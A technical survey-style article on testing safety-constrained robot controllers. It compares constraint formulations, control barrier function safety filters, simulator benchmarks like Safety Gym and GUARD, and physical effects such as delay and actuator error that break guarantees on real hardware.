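# Simulation and physical hardware as testbeds for safety-constrained robot control

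## Constrained control, simulators and physical testbeds

Safety-constrained robot control is the part of robotics concerned with doing a task while keeping certain quantities within limits. For example, a warehouse arm has to move boxes without exceeding a joint speed limit, and a drone has to reach a waypoint while staying at least ten centimetres from any obstacle. A constraint violation is a moment or episode in which such a quantity goes outside its limit. A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. In much recent work the policy is a neural network that engineers tune by reinforcement learning, letting it act many times and strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score.

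Researchers test these policies either in a simulator or on a physical robot, and the two testbeds support different claims about safety. Understanding why requires knowing what a claim of safety asserts, and researchers use the word in several easily confused senses.

### The constrained decision problem

Most of the theory starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. At each time step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its joint angles and speeds, say) and takes an action $a_t$, such as a motor command. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. Every step yields a reward $r$ for progress on the task and a cost $c$ for unsafe behaviour. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

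$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The expectation averages over the random starting state, disturbances, and any randomness in the policy. Many versions also multiply the terms for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one, so that later steps count for less.

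The designer chooses the cost $c$. If $c$ is 1 in every step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, the sum counts violating steps, and $d$ is the average number the designer will tolerate per episode. A robot usually has several limits. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives each constraint its own budget and recommends counting violations of each one separately, because a single total would not show which limit the robot keeps breaking.

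### Three meanings of "safe"

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways of writing the safety condition. Three of them matter most here:

- An **expected-cost constraint** is the condition in the CMDP above. Average cost per episode must be at most $d$.
- A **chance constraint** requires that a whole episode pass without any violation with probability at least $1-\delta$.
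- A **hard constraint** allows no violation at any step. It is a chance constraint with $\delta = 0$.

Suppose a robot arm works in episodes of 1,000 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which a joint exceeds its speed limit. The designer sets $d = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Here are three policies the arm might run.

| Policy | Behaviour | Expected cost | Episodes without violation | Expected cost ≤ 1 | Chance constraint, 95% | Hard constraint |
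|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One violating step in every episode | 1 | 0% | met | broken | broken |
| B | Ten violating steps in one episode out of ten | 1 | 90% | met | broken | broken |
| C | 200 violating steps in one episode out of 100 | 2 | 99% | broken | met | broken |

Policies A and B satisfy the CMDP exactly but fail the other two tests. Policy C exceeds the CMDP's budget but meets the chance constraint, although in its one bad episode the arm runs too fast for a fifth of the time. Someone standing next to the arm might reasonably prefer any of the three, depending on how much harm a single fast step does.

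Damage can vary widely around its average from one episode to the next, even under an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If expected damage must be at most $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$ that probability is five sixths, so a sixth of episodes end with no damage, about a third with more than five units, and about 13 per cent with more than ten. A policy for a hard cap of five units does exactly five units of damage in every episode and earns the same average reward.

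The probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violating steps, so a designer who wants a chance constraint can set the budget $d$ equal to $\delta$ and solve the CMDP. This approach is conservative because it can rule out policies that satisfy the chance constraint. With $d = 0.05$, for example, policy C meets the chance constraint even though its expected number of violating steps is forty times the budget.

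Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) took this route in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* to train policies for a humanoid and a small drone, because learning tended to stall when they imposed the chance constraint directly. Their proof gives the full guarantee only without discounting. The humanoid experiments used $\delta = 0.1$, a discount factor of 0.99 and ten-second episodes with 50 commands per second. For those values, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The policies did far better than that in simulation, and they acknowledge that their guarantees are loose. Still, the case shows that a theorem and an experiment in the same paper may concern different strengths of safety.

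Expected cost cannot be observed directly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety by the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) condition, which requires the expected cost to stay within a budget, and notes that individual runs may exceed that budget. It estimates the expected cost by averaging over a finite number of test runs, which are easy to produce in a simulator.

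A budget is sometimes the natural safety constraint. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before reaching a charger must stay below what the battery holds. The danger comes from the total rather than any single step. But a driver would want the total to stay within the battery's charge on every trip, not just on average. According to Wachi and colleagues, such stricter conditions usually lower the reward a policy can reach.

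### During training or after it

A second distinction concerns when the constraint must hold, because a learning robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues separate methods that satisfy the constraint throughout learning from methods that violate it during training but produce a compliant final policy. Learning by trial while satisfying the constraints is called safe exploration.

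Constraint violations during training have physical consequences only if the learning happens on a physical robot. A simulated humanoid can fall a million times without damaging anything. For a policy trained entirely in simulation, the violations after deployment are therefore the ones that matter, and a low violation rate during training mainly shows how the algorithm behaves.

Fewer of these algorithms guarantee safety than their names suggest. Wachi and colleagues' table lists constrained policy optimisation (CPO), one of the best-known methods for CMDPs, as having no theoretical safety guarantee either during training or after convergence. Methods that guarantee safety during training typically use limits on each step instead of a budget for the episode.

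### Trained-in constraints and safety filters

One way to impose a constraint is to train it into the policy, as the CMDP methods do. After training, the constraint is encoded only as a tendency in the network's weights, and nothing checks the commands as the robot moves.

The alternative is a safety filter, a layer between the policy and the motors. It takes the robot's current state and the policy's proposed command, and changes the command as little as possible to keep the constraint satisfied. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a monitor that decides whether a proposed command is safe, a fallback policy that can always keep the robot in the safe region, and a rule for when to intervene. The simplest rule switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe region. This leaves the policy's commands unchanged for as long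 as possible, but the motion can become jerky if the policy keeps steering the robot towards the edge. Other filters correct the command gradually as the robot approaches the edge.

A filter works with any policy, including one trained without safety constraints. But it needs a mathematical model of how commands change the state, and its protection is only as good as that model and the state measurements. The two approaches can also be used together, in which case the policy trained under constraints gives the filter less to correct.

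### A cart with a speed limit

The most common gradual filter uses a control barrier function (CBF). The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then enforces

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0 ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all, so a state that starts in the safe set stays there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard proof.

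Take a cart of mass $m = 10$ kg that must not exceed 1 m/s. A motor pushes it with force $u$, and friction resists with a force of $2v$ newtons at speed $v$, so $10\,\dot v = u - 2v$. The natural barrier function is the remaining margin, $h = 1 - v$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the CBF condition becomes a ceiling on the force:

$$u \le 2v + 20(1 - v).$$

If the policy always outputs 15 N, the filter changes nothing up to about 0.28 m/s, because the ceiling is above 15 N. The filter cuts the force to 11 N at 0.5 m/s, 3.8 N at 0.9 m/s, and 2 N at 1 m/s, which is just enough to balance friction. The cart therefore approaches the speed limit without crossing it. If a push takes it to 1.1 m/s, the ceiling drops to 0.2 N and the cart slows down again. Ames and colleagues describe this return towards the safe set as a practical benefit, since noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of it.

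The cart was an easy case partly because the force acts directly on its speed and so appears in $\dot h$. If the limit were a wall, with $h$ the distance to it, then $\dot h = -v$ would not contain the force, and the filter could not satisfy the basic condition by changing the force. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) refers to extended versions of the method for such cases. The cart also had enough braking force. On a ten-degree downhill slope, gravity adds about 17 N, and holding the cart at 1 m/s takes 15 N of braking. If the motor can brake with only 10 N, no permitted command satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when safety and actuator limits conflict in this way. For a robot with many joints, the hard part is finding a valid $h$, and Wang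 and colleagues note that there is no universal method for doing so.

Real controllers also issue commands at intervals, so the discrete version of the filter limits how far $h$ may drop between one step and the next. At 50 commands per second, the cart's margin may shrink by at most about 4 per cent per command.

### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator advances a modelled robot through time in small steps. In MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics groups use, each step computes the accelerations that follow from the current state and command, then integrates them over a short interval to get the next state. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) splits the chain more finely. An actuator model turns the command into joint torques, the dynamics turn torques into accelerations, and a numerical integrator turns accelerations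 into new speeds and positions. For the cart, a basic version of the whole computation fits on one line:

$$v_{\text{next}} = v + \Delta t\,\frac{u - 2v}{10}.$$

The simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in *∇Mimic* (2026) has 29 motorised joints, 31 rigid bodies and 502 pairs of surfaces that can touch. The policy issues a command every 20 milliseconds, and the physics engine holds that command fixed while it computes four steps of 5 milliseconds each. This difference in rates matters for safety claims because software that checks a constraint only when the policy issues a command can miss a brief violation between commands.

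Contact is difficult to simulate because forces jump when surfaces meet. MuJoCo replaces the true contact problem with a smoother approximation that lets bodies sink slightly into each other. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) uses this approximation despite the unrealistic overlap because it is fast and always has a solution. A limit on contact force in the simulator therefore applies to the approximated force.

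The designer has to supply the physics engine with masses and shapes, friction coefficients, an actuator model with delays and torque limits, and a sensor model with noise and lag. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds the less visible decisions about what to leave out and how to divide continuous motion into time steps. Any of these choices can create a sim-to-real gap, a difference between how the system behaves in simulation and on the robot. *Physical AI* (2026) sorts these gaps into four kinds: errors in the dynamics, in the simulated observations, in the range of situations covered, and in the definition of success. The last kind is easy to overlook, and because of it a simulator may count an episode as a success when the laboratory would count it as a failure.

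### The physical testbed and the arrangements in between

A physical testbed must measure the robot's state, which a simulator provides exactly. It uses joint encoders, inertial sensors and often a motion-capture system, so measurement errors affect the recorded violation rate. Commands and measurements travel over a communication link that adds delay. Most robots also run a fast low-level controller beneath the policy. For instance, Mestres and colleagues' humanoid policy outputs target joint positions, which a separate controller converts into torques.

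The remaining parts protect people and equipment. An emergency stop cuts motor power or brings the machine to a controlled halt, though a humanoid or a drone falls without power. A human supervisor watches the robot, resets it after each trial and decides when to press the emergency stop. Both affect the results, because the supervisor may end a trial just before a violation that would otherwise have been recorded.

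As a step between simulator and robot, researchers can run a sim-to-sim test, in which they train a policy in one simulator and run it in a second, deliberately different one. For example, *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes that engines such as PhysX grew out of games and animation, where motion had to look plausible, while MuJoCo and Drake aim at physical accuracy for robotics. A policy that still works in the second simulator probably does not exploit a quirk of one contact model, but it may still fail on the robot if both simulators use the same wrong mass.

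Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects part of the real system, typically the on-board computer and sometimes the motors, to a simulation of everything else. It exposes late messages and missed computing deadlines without putting a whole robot at risk, but the simulated parts still have modelling errors.

On any testbed, a demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, while an experiment measures how it performs under stated conditions, usually against an alternative. Mestres and colleagues ran experiments in simulation, comparing violation rates per episode with those of rival algorithms over five random seeds. They demonstrated the policies on the physical humanoid and drone with images and videos, but reported no violation rate on the hardware.

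## Questions that simulation can answer

A violation rate measured only in simulation may be enough evidence, depending on the claim. Showing that one algorithm breaks a limit less often than another requires different evidence from showing how often a particular humanoid will fall in a particular warehouse. Most research claims about constrained control belong to one of six types, which the table illustrates with the cart and its 1 m/s speed limit.

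| Type of claim | Example | What simulation can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of a theorem | If the model of the cart is exact, the filter keeps the speed within the limit | Whether the code behaves as the proof predicts when the assumptions hold |
| Comparison | One filter breaks the limit less often than another under identical conditions | Which filter does better on the simulated cart |
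| Effect of a component | Violations fell because of the filter and not because of the new policy | What each part contributes on the simulated cart |
| Robustness | The limit holds for every mass from 8 to 12 kg | Whether it holds for simulated carts in that range |
| Existence of a failure | Some combination of load and floor makes the cart too fast | A candidate failure, which someone must check for realism |
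| Absolute violation rate | The real cart breaks the limit in fewer than one delivery in 10,000 | Not answerable by simulation alone |

### What follows from a model

The cart's filter caps the motor force at $2v + 20(1-v)$ newtons, and the proof that this keeps the speed within the limit assumes that the cap updates continuously. If the cap instead updates every $\Delta t$ seconds, a cart driven at the cap loses a fraction of about $2\Delta t$ of its remaining margin $1-v$ between updates. At 50 commands per second the cart never crosses the limit. If more than about half a second passes between commands, the fraction exceeds one and the cart overshoots. Simulating both cases confirms the theorem where its assumption holds and shows how far apart the updates can be before the cart exceeds the limit.

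Simulating a system in which every assumption holds exactly is also a good way to find bugs. If the simulated cart still goes too fast, either the code or the proof is wrong. A run without a violation is weaker evidence, because simulation tests only the starting states that somebody tried, while a proof covers all of them.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark suited to this kind of test. It has only three systems: a cart balancing a pole, a drone restricted to one dimension and a drone restricted to two. But it provides the equations of motion in symbolic form, which a model-based filter needs, and evaluates each constraint at every step. A user can change the simulated masses, add noise to the measurements or push the drone with a simulated wind, and so violate the controller's assumptions by a known and repeatable amount.

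Robustness claims extend the same idea to a whole family of models. Let the cart's true friction be $bv$ newtons, while the filter still assumes $2v$. If the policy keeps pushing as hard as the filter allows, the cart settles at the speed where the cap equals the friction:

$$20 - 18v = bv, \qquad v = \frac{20}{18+b}.$$

The cart settles at exactly 1 m/s with $b=2$, at 0.95 m/s with $b=3$, and at 1.05 m/s with $b=1$, which breaks the limit. The formula does not include the mass, so the filter tolerates errors in the mass but not an overestimate of the friction. No such formula exists for a humanoid with dozens of uncertain parameters, so researchers sample combinations of parameter values and may miss a rare unsafe one.

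The violation at $b=1$ matters only if a real cart can have friction that low, which an engineer can check by letting the cart coast. A 10 kg cart takes about 3.5 seconds to lose half its speed with $b=2$, and about 6.9 seconds with $b=1$. If no cart in the warehouse ever coasts that long, the failure is an artefact of the simulated range. If one does, perhaps after its wheels are oiled, the researchers have found a real hazard before anyone was exposed to it. In a more complicated simulator, a failure may come from the contact model or an unrealistic delay, so it is sensible to reproduce it in a second simulator before trying it on hardware. Finding no failures proves less, because a simulator that leaves out worn wheels cannot produce a failure caused by them.

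Friction also shows why simulation alone cannot establish the absolute violation rate. If each simulated cart gets a random value of $b$, spread evenly between 1 and 3, half the carts will break the limit. If $b$ is spread evenly between 1.8 and 3.8 instead, only a tenth will, with the same controller and simulator. A million runs would estimate either rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but no number of runs can show which range describes the warehouse. Researchers have to measure that on real carts, along with the frequency of collisions, sensor faults and everything else that the simulation draws at random. A simulated rate becomes useful evidence about a robot once researchers have measured how closely simulated results agree with results from the physical robot.

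### Identical conditions and paired starts

Comparisons on physical robots are noisy because the battery drains, the motors warm up, and the person resetting the robot never puts it back in exactly the same place. A simulator can restore a state exactly and replay the same disturbances by reusing the random seed that generated them. Two controllers can therefore face the same starting position, obstacles and pushes, and the simulator can count their constraint violations without sensor noise.

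Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of violating steps that two controllers incur in an episode, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them when they share a start. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The variance of the difference between the two controllers' results is $2\sigma^2$ with separate random starts, where $\rho$ is zero, and falls to a fifth of that, $0.4\sigma^2$, with shared starts and $\rho = 0.8$. It falls because when an episode is hard for both controllers, the shared difficulty cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

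Suppose the controllers average 10 and 8 violating steps per episode, with a standard deviation of 10 each. After 100 episodes per controller with separate starts, the standard error of the difference is 1.4, so a gap of 2 could easily be chance. With paired starts and a correlation of $\rho=0.8$ between paired episodes, the standard error is 0.63, and the gap is more than three standard errors. Without pairing, the same precision would take 500 episodes per controller. The correlation may be lower, however, because two episodes may have little in common once one simulated robot stumbles and the other doesn't. At $\rho=0.5$, pairing only halves the variance of the difference.

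Pairing test episodes also doesn't reduce the larger variation between training runs. A reinforcement learning algorithm produces a different policy with each training seed, so a thousand test episodes of one policy provide little evidence about the algorithm as a whole. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by training eight methods with 20 seeds each on eight simulated tasks. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean score on either side. This fell to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five, after which extra seeds helped little. On two of the tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to agree, so a comparison based on three seeds can look more certain than it is.

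Repeating training on this scale is practical only in simulation. Each run in the study lasted 500 million steps. The simulated humanoid acts every 15 milliseconds, so one run equals about 87 days of uninterrupted movement, and ten runs equal more than two years. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the humanoid in parallel on one graphics processor and reaches about 340,000 steps per second, so the physics for one run takes about 25 minutes, excluding learning time.

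### Violations during learning

In simulation, researchers can let an algorithm fail freely and count the failures. Two algorithms may learn equally safe policies but cause very different amounts of damage during training, which would matter to anyone planning to train on a physical robot.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total training cost divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the budget. They preferred to count all cost, including cost within the budget, reasoning that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. Tomilin and colleagues count only the excess over the budget, which shows when an algorithm failed its constraint but does not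 distinguish an algorithm that always uses its full budget from one that never incurs any cost.

Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods throughout training on a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk below a speed limit. All four were within the safety budget at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of these was P3O, whose average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. The fourth method, FOCOPS, never exceeded the budget but barely learned the task. Comparing the methods therefore requires both their violations throughout training and their task performance.

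*CAPSULE* (2026) compares methods over a million training steps with five seeds. On a one-legged hopping robot, the method with the highest reward also had the most violations, because its extra reward came from ignoring the constraint.

### Safety Gym and its descendants

Most of these experiments are based on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for reinforcement learning under constraints. A robot moves around a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is a point that can turn and drive, a small two-wheeled car, or a four-legged machine named Doggo. Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty, and the lowest has no constraints, which leaves 18 constrained environments. The software randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a route.

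The obstacles include fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The most common are hazards, circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not enter. By default, each step with an unsafe contact or inside a hazard counts as one violation. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 violations per episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy classed as safe may still commit violations in 2.5 per cent of its steps.

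Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, with three constrained ones. Two of these were Lagrangian methods, which subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, raising the penalty during training while the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. The third was CPO, which is designed to keep every policy update within the budget. Averaged over the 18 environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO cut the excess over the budget to about 3 per cent of plain PPO's, but earned only 24 per cent of its reward. CPO earned 78 per cent of plain PPO's reward, but its excess was 59 per cent of plain PPO's. This contradicted the experiments in the original CPO paper, and Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors that mattered more in harder environments. They used only three seeds per environment, which is few for any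 single task, but a gap that large across 18 environments is unlikely to be chance.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on a maintained version of MuJoCo and added more robots, tasks with several agents, camera observations, and tasks in which familiar simulated walkers must stay below a speed limit. It also provided a library of 16 algorithms. On the speed-limit tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO reduced cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent compared with plain PPO. The library's version of CPO stayed within the cost budget on all six speed-limit tasks but exceeded it on all four navigation tasks in the same comparison, which supports the view that CPO's reliability depends on the task.

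*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents a test suite with a different purpose. The suite takes standard simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid walk, and adds the difficulties of real machines one at a time: delays, limited data, hidden state, and constraints that the robot should rarely or never violate. Users can adjust the severity of each difficulty, including the constraints, to find the point at which an algorithm stops working. When the researchers combined several difficulties, two of the strongest algorithms of the time failed quickly even at mild settings. Results like this concern robustness within a stated family of simulated systems, so the simulated humanoid doesn't need to resemble any particular machine.

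### Isolating a component

A new method usually differs from the other methods it is compared with in several ways, so a better score does not show which difference was responsible. To find out, researchers switch one component on or off and hold everything else fixed. They can do this more fully in simulation than in any laboratory.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark with 72 test settings that combine eight robots, including arms and a drone, with tasks such as chasing a target or defending an area. All its constrained methods use TRPO as the underlying learning algorithm, with the same network size and training procedure, so differences in the results should come from how each method handles constraints.

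One comparison is between CPO and PCPO, a variant that adds a separate projection step to move the policy back towards the constraint set after each update. Projection made the simulated drone much safer but reduced its reward somewhat. On a six-joint arm, it lowered the reward without improving safety. The effect of a component therefore depends on the robot as well as the simulator, and a claim that projection makes learning safer would need to name the robots it covers.

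Another comparison tested a safety layer that corrects each action using a linear prediction of its cost. The prediction worked well for the drone and a three-joint arm but poorly for a four-legged robot, whose dynamics are far from linear. The alternative method learns the full cost function and also corrects actions by a different procedure, so the result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' explanation but does not establish that the linear prediction caused the poor performance.

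They also kept the cost rule fixed and changed the constraint, replacing static hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot. Costs for the unconstrained algorithm rose, significantly for some robots. The constrained methods had a target cost of zero throughout. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero allows no violations, which turns the usual budget into a hard constraint. CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching that target.

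### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Tomilin and colleagues produced the broadest recent ranking, comparing seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds for each. They gave a win to the method with the highest reward among those whose average cost per episode stayed below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Tasks within budget |
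|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the budget is exceeded | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost in each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Penalty that adapts in both directions | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adaptive penalty with damped adjustments | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% |
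| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the observations | 1 | 25% |

No method dominates, and the ranking depends on what the reader values. P3O has the most wins. Ray and colleagues proposed ranking any policy that violates its constraint below every policy that satisfies it, and by that standard the Lagrangian method has the best record. It stays within the constraint but gives up reward to do so. This is one of the more consistent findings in the literature. It appeared in 2019, in GUARD, and again in 2026 with new code and mostly new tasks.

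Plain PPO's two wins point to a weakness in the tasks. On the easiest versions of two tasks, the behavior that earns the most reward already stays under the budget, so the constraint has no effect and the comparison measures only reward. Learning from camera images instead of exact positions was too hard for every method, including plain PPO, on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods lost reward and still did not reliably stay within the budget.

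Whether a policy passes can also depend on when training stops. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most algorithms in its tests failed to settle on a consistently safe policy because learning oscillated around the constraint boundary. A policy saved during training may therefore satisfy the constraint even if one saved shortly afterwards violates it.

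Rankings by average cost may not hold under stricter definitions of safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks under hard constraints, reports each method's probability of safety alongside its reward, and marks those below 50 per cent. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses limits on each step, so it had to convert the benchmark's budget $d$ into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$. For a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold would be 0.25, whereas 25 violations over 1,000 steps average 0.025. The two figures differ tenfold because the first treats the budget as a discounted sum and the second as an undiscounted one.

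### Objections to simulated benchmarks

Driving a simulated dot around painted circles can test claims about algorithms, though critics can fairly point out that it has little to do with robot safety. An algorithm that can't keep the dot out of a circle when it has perfect information is unlikely to do better with a humanoid, but success with the dot is no evidence that the humanoid is safe. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems but not exact simulations of them, and Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to complex real applications.

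The simplified costs are harder to defend, because a simulator that does not represent damage will count a task as a success even if the robot breaks something. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every simulated object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when forces, temperatures or spilled liquids exceed set thresholds. They tested GR00T, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands, on household tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of runs, but without damage in only 4 per cent. It turned on a stove in 88 per cent of runs, but safely in only 8 per cent.

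Those figures depend on thresholds set by hand for each object, so they are not estimates of how many microwaves GR00T would break. The comparison between policies has better support. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations they had filtered for damage and another on demonstrations collected without damage feedback, then ran both on a physical arm. Over two tasks with ten trials each, the first policy behaved unsafely in 15 per cent of trials and the second in 75 per cent, with similar rates of task completion. The researchers judged safety by eye, looking for toppled objects and water on a laptop, but the difference was in the direction the simulation had predicted.

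Another objection is that researchers tune their methods to the benchmark. Shuffled layouts stop a policy from memorising a route, but researchers can still try settings until the new method wins. On one box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced a single setting that limits the size of PPO's updates and is unrelated to safety. The reward of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS, the previous leader.

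Differences between implementations can matter as much. Ji and colleagues compared implementations of the same algorithms from different code libraries. On the humanoid speed-limit task, the Lagrangian version of TRPO broke the constraint in their own library, at 2.38 times the budget, but met it in another, at 0.79 times. The rewards were nearly equal.

The remedy is to tune every method with the same effort, publish the settings, and hold back some tasks until the tuning is finished. Fast simulators make this practical. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. But a fast simulator does not protect against a selective choice of tasks. Zhao and colleagues write in their overall summary that safety-layer methods reduce cost, the measure of safety violations, better than Lagrangian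 methods do, but the Lagrangian methods were safer in their comparison on four selected settings.

The most serious objection is that a learning algorithm optimises against the simulator, including its errors. If the software checks a speed limit only when the policy issues a command, a policy can earn reward by moving too fast between checks. If the contact model lets a gripper sink slightly into an object, a policy may learn to rely on a grip that is impossible on a real gripper. Using many seeds and paired starts does not prevent this, because every run contains the same error. The error can also distort the ranking of algorithms, since the one that searches hardest for reward is the most likely to find it.

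Checking constraints at every step of the physics engine detects violations that occur between commands. To see whether errors in the physics affect a comparison of methods, researchers can run all the trained policies in a second simulator and check whether the ranking stays the same. Finding an error that both simulators share requires a measurement on the robot.

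## Physical effects that break constraints on real robots

Proofs and simulators often share the same assumptions about the robot, so a constraint can hold in every simulated run and still be violated on hardware. Six physical effects recur in hardware experiments, and each breaks a different assumption.

| Effect | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Delay | A command acts at once, on the state that the sensors have just measured |
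| Actuator error | The motors produce the torque or position that the controller commands |
| State-estimation lag | The controller has the robot's current speeds and the current external forces |
| Wrong mass or missing part | The model describes the machine in the laboratory |
| Contact and impact | Contact forces follow the simulator's approximation |
| Missed computation deadline | A newly checked command reaches the motors in every control period |

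### Delay

If a robot moves at 1 m/s and its motors respond 40 ms after a sensor reading, it travels $1 \times 0.04 = 0.04$ m, or 4 cm, before any correction takes effect. With the same delay, a drone that must stay 10 cm from obstacles loses 40 per cent of that margin at 1 m/s and 80 per cent at 2 m/s.

This unplanned travel comes on top of the braking distance. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the distance needed to stop is

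$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1 m/s and $a = 5$ m/s², the robot travels 4 cm before the brakes act and another 10 cm while braking. A filter whose model omits the delay commands full braking 10 cm from a wall. The brakes start to act 6 cm from the wall, and the robot hits it at 0.63 m/s. In a simulator without delay, the same filter stops the robot just before the wall.

*Physical AI* approximates a robot's total delay as the sum of the delays from perception, state estimation, the policy's own computation, communication and actuation. The total varies widely between machines. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) reports a measured delay of 76 ms on the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 four-legged robot, compared with less than 5 ms for the motors on typical research platforms. Delay is also a problem in robot air hockey, where the puck moves fast.

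At 50 commands per second, a 76 ms delay means that almost four commands are on their way to the motors at any time. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) shows that a filter then cannot check only the current state, because the commands already sent cannot be changed and will move the robot before the new one takes effect. The filter should instead predict the robot's state at the moment the new command takes effect and apply the safety condition to that state.

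Prediction depends on the model, and a longer delay gives the model's errors more time to grow. *Where to Put Safety?* (2026) tested this on a simulated three-joint arm avoiding two obstacles. With a predictive filter, the number of unsafe runs rose from 4 to 18 as the delay became longer and less certain. A local filter without prediction intervened very late, and the arm came about a hundred times closer to the safety boundary. Combining the two filters kept the arm safe in every run.

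Emergency stops also have delays. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out a test plan that divides an industrial humanoid's response into stages, from detecting a person to coming to a standstill. The plan labels each figure as specified, configured or measured, and uses synchronised high-speed video to time the mechanical stop. The labels are useful because a reaction time from a data sheet is easily confused with a measured one when both appear in the same table. The plan calls for 20 to 30 trials per scenario where resources allow.

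### Actuators and state estimates

Even a command that arrives on time may not produce the intended motion. Motors have limited torque, respond slowly to rapid changes, and may not move at all for very small commands. The Mini Pupper 2's servos follow an oscillating position command less and less accurately as its frequency rises above 3 Hz.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, measured the resulting error on a Unitree G1 humanoid. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot's arm towards one of two neighbouring electrical switches, while a CBF filter kept the tool at least 50 mm from the other. In each of 12 rounds, the operator deliberately drove the tool towards the wrong switch. The commanded position never came closer to it than 50.00 mm, but the position measured by the joint encoders reached 49.04 mm, probably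 because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands.

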